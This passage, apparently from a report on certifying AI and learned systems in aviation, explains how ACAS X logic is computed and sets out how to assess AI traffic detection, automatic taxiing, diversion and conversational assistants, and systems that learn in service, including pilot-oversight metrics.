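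The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. In standard notation, it solves this equation:

*V*(*x*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*x*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) *V*(*x*′)]

*V*(*x*) is the lowest expected total cost from situation *x* onwards, *C*(*x*, *a*) is the immediate cost of advisory *a*, and *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) is the probability that situation *x*′ comes next. The sum covers every possible next situation. The computer stores the results in a table, which the aircraft's equipment reads once a second.

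Suppose, as an invented example, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and five for an instruction to climb. If the chance of a near-collision without an alert is 0.2%, silence has an expected penalty of two points and is the better choice. If the chance is 2%, the expected penalty for silence is 20 points. If climbing cuts that chance to 0.1%, the instruction has an expected penalty of 5 + 1 = 6 points, so the table's entry is an instruction to climb.

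The engineers revised the costs and repeated the calculation nine times over 15 months. They measured safety, disruption to normal traffic and how acceptable pilots would find the advisories. The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals (advisories that change direction) as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The costs the engineers had set made this the best answer, so they raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite.

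| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally | 59% lower |
| Disruptive instructions to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | About two-thirds fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Advisories that later became stronger | 6% more |

The engineers counted reversals because pilots had identified them as a problem when TCAS was new. They therefore found the worst behaviour of the new logic through existing practice, even though that behaviour had a new cause.

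At the third step, the pilot's hazards look much the same as before. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that designers made ACAS Xa alerts equivalent to TCAS alerts to limit retraining and confusion. *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* provides for the same procedures and interaction. Engineers can also plot the table to show which advisory it gives at each altitude and time before the aircraft pass.

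Pilots' responses remain a weak point. In their 2013 paper, Holland and colleagues used a standard pilot model in their simulations and left simulations with varied responses and with real pilots for further work. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond as assumed, and extend the method to allow for uncertainty about the response. The benefits in the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* are likewise for cases where pilots follow their advisories. But TCAS has the same weakness, since it cannot help a pilot who ignores its advisories.

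Existing human factors practice is therefore enough for ACAS Xa, but the logic needs separate engineering scrutiny. Kochenderfer (2010) expected this division, writing that simulation and flight tests would remain the core of certification but that checking computer-generated logic would involve more than studying the logic itself.

The verdict does not extend to every version. ACAS Xu, for drones, adds horizontal advisories and advisories that combine a turn with a climb or descent. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* tested whether 16 pilots could respond to the new guidance and comply with it. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) collected pilots' opinions of its displays and alerts. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) studied automated manoeuvring in the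 rotorcraft version. These versions needed new pilot studies because the pilot's task had changed, and a programmed system with the same advisories would have needed them too.

### AI traffic detection

A conventional traffic display that relies on other aircraft's transponders misses aircraft without them, a limitation that pilots can learn in one sentence. A camera with a neural network can find some of those aircraft, but nobody can fully list what it will miss. This is the property to name at the fourth step.

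Flagging helps little when a traffic detector misses an aircraft. EASA's visual landing example switches off its guidance when an image is unfamiliar or the uncertainty is high. A traffic detector could do the same in haze or glare, but if it misses a glider in an ordinary scene, the display looks the same as it would for an empty sky. For most missed aircraft, *s* is probably close to zero, and safety depends on whether the pilot is still looking outside.

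Average results could hide the danger. Suppose pilots without the display miss 40% of nearby aircraft. With the display, they notice everything it shows, but they look outside less and miss 70% of the aircraft the camera misses. If the camera misses 5% of all aircraft, pilots miss 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%, far fewer than before. But if it misses 60% of white gliders, pilots miss 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of them, slightly more than before.

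This system needs an adapted means of compliance. The manufacturer should report detection rates by type of aircraft, background and light, and measure how much pilots look outside with and without the display. Until those results are available, the manufacturer should state the system's function as drawing attention to some aircraft, and should not suggest that an empty display means clear airspace. A drone that used the same camera for collision avoidance would need stronger evidence, because no pilot is on board to look outside.

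### The diversion assistant

The earlier evaluation showed that existing practice covers most of this system. The conventional filter for short runways could also check fuel. If the filter stopped 95% of dangerous recommendations, uncaught errors would fall by 95%, as long as pilots caught the same share of the rest as before.

The remaining errors might be harder to catch. An airport could pass every individual check and still be a poor choice because of a combination of gusts, a wet runway and high ground nearby. A programmed ranking could also overlook this combination, but a learned ranking has no formula that designers can check for the omission, and the reasons displayed may be wrong.

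These differences justify adapting the means of compliance by adding tests of the explanations and of each retrained version. Pilots do not need a separate set of rules for using the assistant, because they have the same task with either kind of ranking and can check the same facts.

### Automatic taxiing

Boeing has been researching a system that taxis an airliner between the gate and the runway. According to EASA, which has worked with Boeing on the project, the system receives the controller's spoken clearance, reads it back, plans a route and steers the aircraft. The crew confirms the route before the aircraft moves, then monitors and can take over. The system detects obstacles by laser, and Boeing planned to add cameras to classify them.

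These functions need to be assessed separately because they pose different hazards. Steering and braking along a confirmed route are similar to what an autopilot does, and existing practice on modes, displays and takeover is adequate for them.

Speech recognition may turn one valid taxi instruction into another. The system reads the clearance back without waiting for the pilot's approval, although the crew can correct it and must still confirm the route. By default, the aircraft stops at each holding point unless the clearance allows it to continue, which limits the harm. Evaluators should insert misheard clearances that produce plausible routes and count how many the crews notice.

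Obstacle detection leaves the pilot the least time to catch an error. In five seconds, an aircraft travels about 77 metres at 30 knots and about 26 metres at 10 knots. A pilot who needs five seconds to notice that the system has not reacted may catch the error at the lower speed but hit the obstacle at the higher one.

A programmed rule could stop the aircraft for any object that the laser measures in its path, however the camera classifies it. The learned part could then help decide whether to follow or go around an obstacle, but could not cancel the stop. Detection and speech recognition need adapted means of compliance, and it is sensible to limit the aircraft to low speed at first.

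### A conversational assistant

In May 2026 Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The two initial uses are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*). Pilot assistance could range from finding a page in a manual to advising on an emergency, so the first step of the procedure matters a great deal here.

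EASA describes a narrow use that could be fairly easy to assess. The system picks out radio frequencies from a controller's instructions and suggests them to the pilot, who checks each one before tuning the radio. EASA notes a risk of complacency. EASA also expects the system to help when the audio is poor, which is when the software is most likely to get a frequency wrong and the pilot is least able to notice the error.

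An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead an evaluator. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 calls are clear and 1,000 are noisy. The system mishears 0.1% of the clear calls, and pilots catch 90% of those errors. It mishears 5% of the noisy calls, and pilots catch 30% of those. The system therefore makes 59 errors, and pilots miss about 36. If evaluators planted errors evenly across all calls, they would find that pilots catch 84% and would expect them to miss only about nine of the 59. Evaluators should instead divide planted errors between clear and noisy calls in the same proportion as the system's own errors.

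A programmed check against the published frequencies for the area would flag some mistakes, but it would miss a wrong frequency that is also on the list. With that check and a realistic test, existing practice is nearly enough for this function.

Open-ended advice is different because a language model can confirm the pilot's mistake, as the chatbot did in the Telluride simulation. The manufacturer could limit the assistant to finding and displaying exact passages from the aircraft's approved manual. The assistant could still choose the wrong passage, but the pilot would be reading approved text. Advice in the model's own words needs new requirements, such as how the assistant shows its source and what it does when it has none.

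### A system that learns in service

Suppose the taxi system adjusted its obstacle detector after every trip. The detector's accuracy could stay the same while its monitor got worse. If *s* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, five times as many errors would reach the operator without a warning, and a manufacturer that tracked only accuracy would see no change.

Pilots would have tested only the original version before approval, so the system needs new requirements for continuing assessment. For now, the manufacturer should freeze it between approved updates. Narrower learning could be acceptable if engineers can test every setting the system might reach, for example if it only chooses among ten levels of display brightness to suit a pilot's preference.

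### What would reverse the verdicts

| System | Verdict | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Existing practice for pilots, separate scrutiny of the logic | Pilots respond later or less often than they do to TCAS |
| AI traffic detection | Adapted means of compliance and a limited function | The camera's misses follow conditions that pilots can recognise, and pilots look outside as much as before |
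| Diversion assistant | Existing practice, a conventional filter and some extra tests | Crews accept more dangerous rankings than they do from an equally accurate programmed version |
| Automatic taxiing | Existing practice for steering and braking, adapted means of compliance for detection and speech | Monitoring crews catch missed obstacles and misheard clearances as reliably as crews taxiing by hand |
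| Conversational assistant | New requirements for open-ended advice, narrow functions first | Its errors are no more frequent than those of a manual search, and pilots catch them as often |
| System that learns in service | New requirements, frozen until they exist | Engineers show that every version it could become stays within tested limits |

The comparisons in the table should use the system's intended operators and operating conditions. For example, a result from test pilots in good weather could not reverse the conclusion about traffic detection.

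### Where evaluators go wrong

Using the label "AI" to decide whether a system needs separate treatment is a mistake, because an evaluator could spend weeks on the classification without learning anything about the pilot's task. For example, the FAA describes the risk models in ACAS X as products of machine learning, but the system's developers describe optimising a model, which is different from training a network on examples. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposal covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning. ACAS X might fall outside that description.

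The AI label can also make the programmed alternative look safer than it is. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in US terminal areas occurred during normal operations. A manufacturer, on the other hand, can use the label to excuse poor understanding. The European Cockpit Association, quoted by Halldale, rejects the idea that calling a system AI makes "a lower level of control or understanding" possible or necessary.

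Evaluators also go wrong when they count human oversight as a safeguard without testing it. The analysis of Boeing's taxi system assigns pilots the duty of overseeing the system and intervening, but gives no value for *d*. Suppose a manufacturer assumes that operators of the learned adviser catch 99% of unflagged errors, when they catch only 30%. It would predict five uncaught errors in a million uses, but there would be 350.

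EASA suggests that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable, but it rewards a company for claiming that its staff check everything. The company should have to show that its staff find planted errors during an ordinary working day.

The third mistake is to conclude that there is no difference because a test didn't detect one. Suppose evaluators compare a learned adviser with a programmed one, using 12 crews for each, and find no statistically significant difference in the share of errors that crews catch. If the true shares were 30% and 50%, a test this small would usually miss the difference. The evaluators would need about 93 crews for each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

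The same small trial would not show that AI is more dangerous. If a larger trial is too expensive, the manufacturer can calculate the risk with the lowest value of *d* that the results allow. If the risk is still acceptable, existing practice is enough for that hazard. If it is not, the manufacturer can add an independent check or narrow the function without establishing exactly how the two advisers differ.
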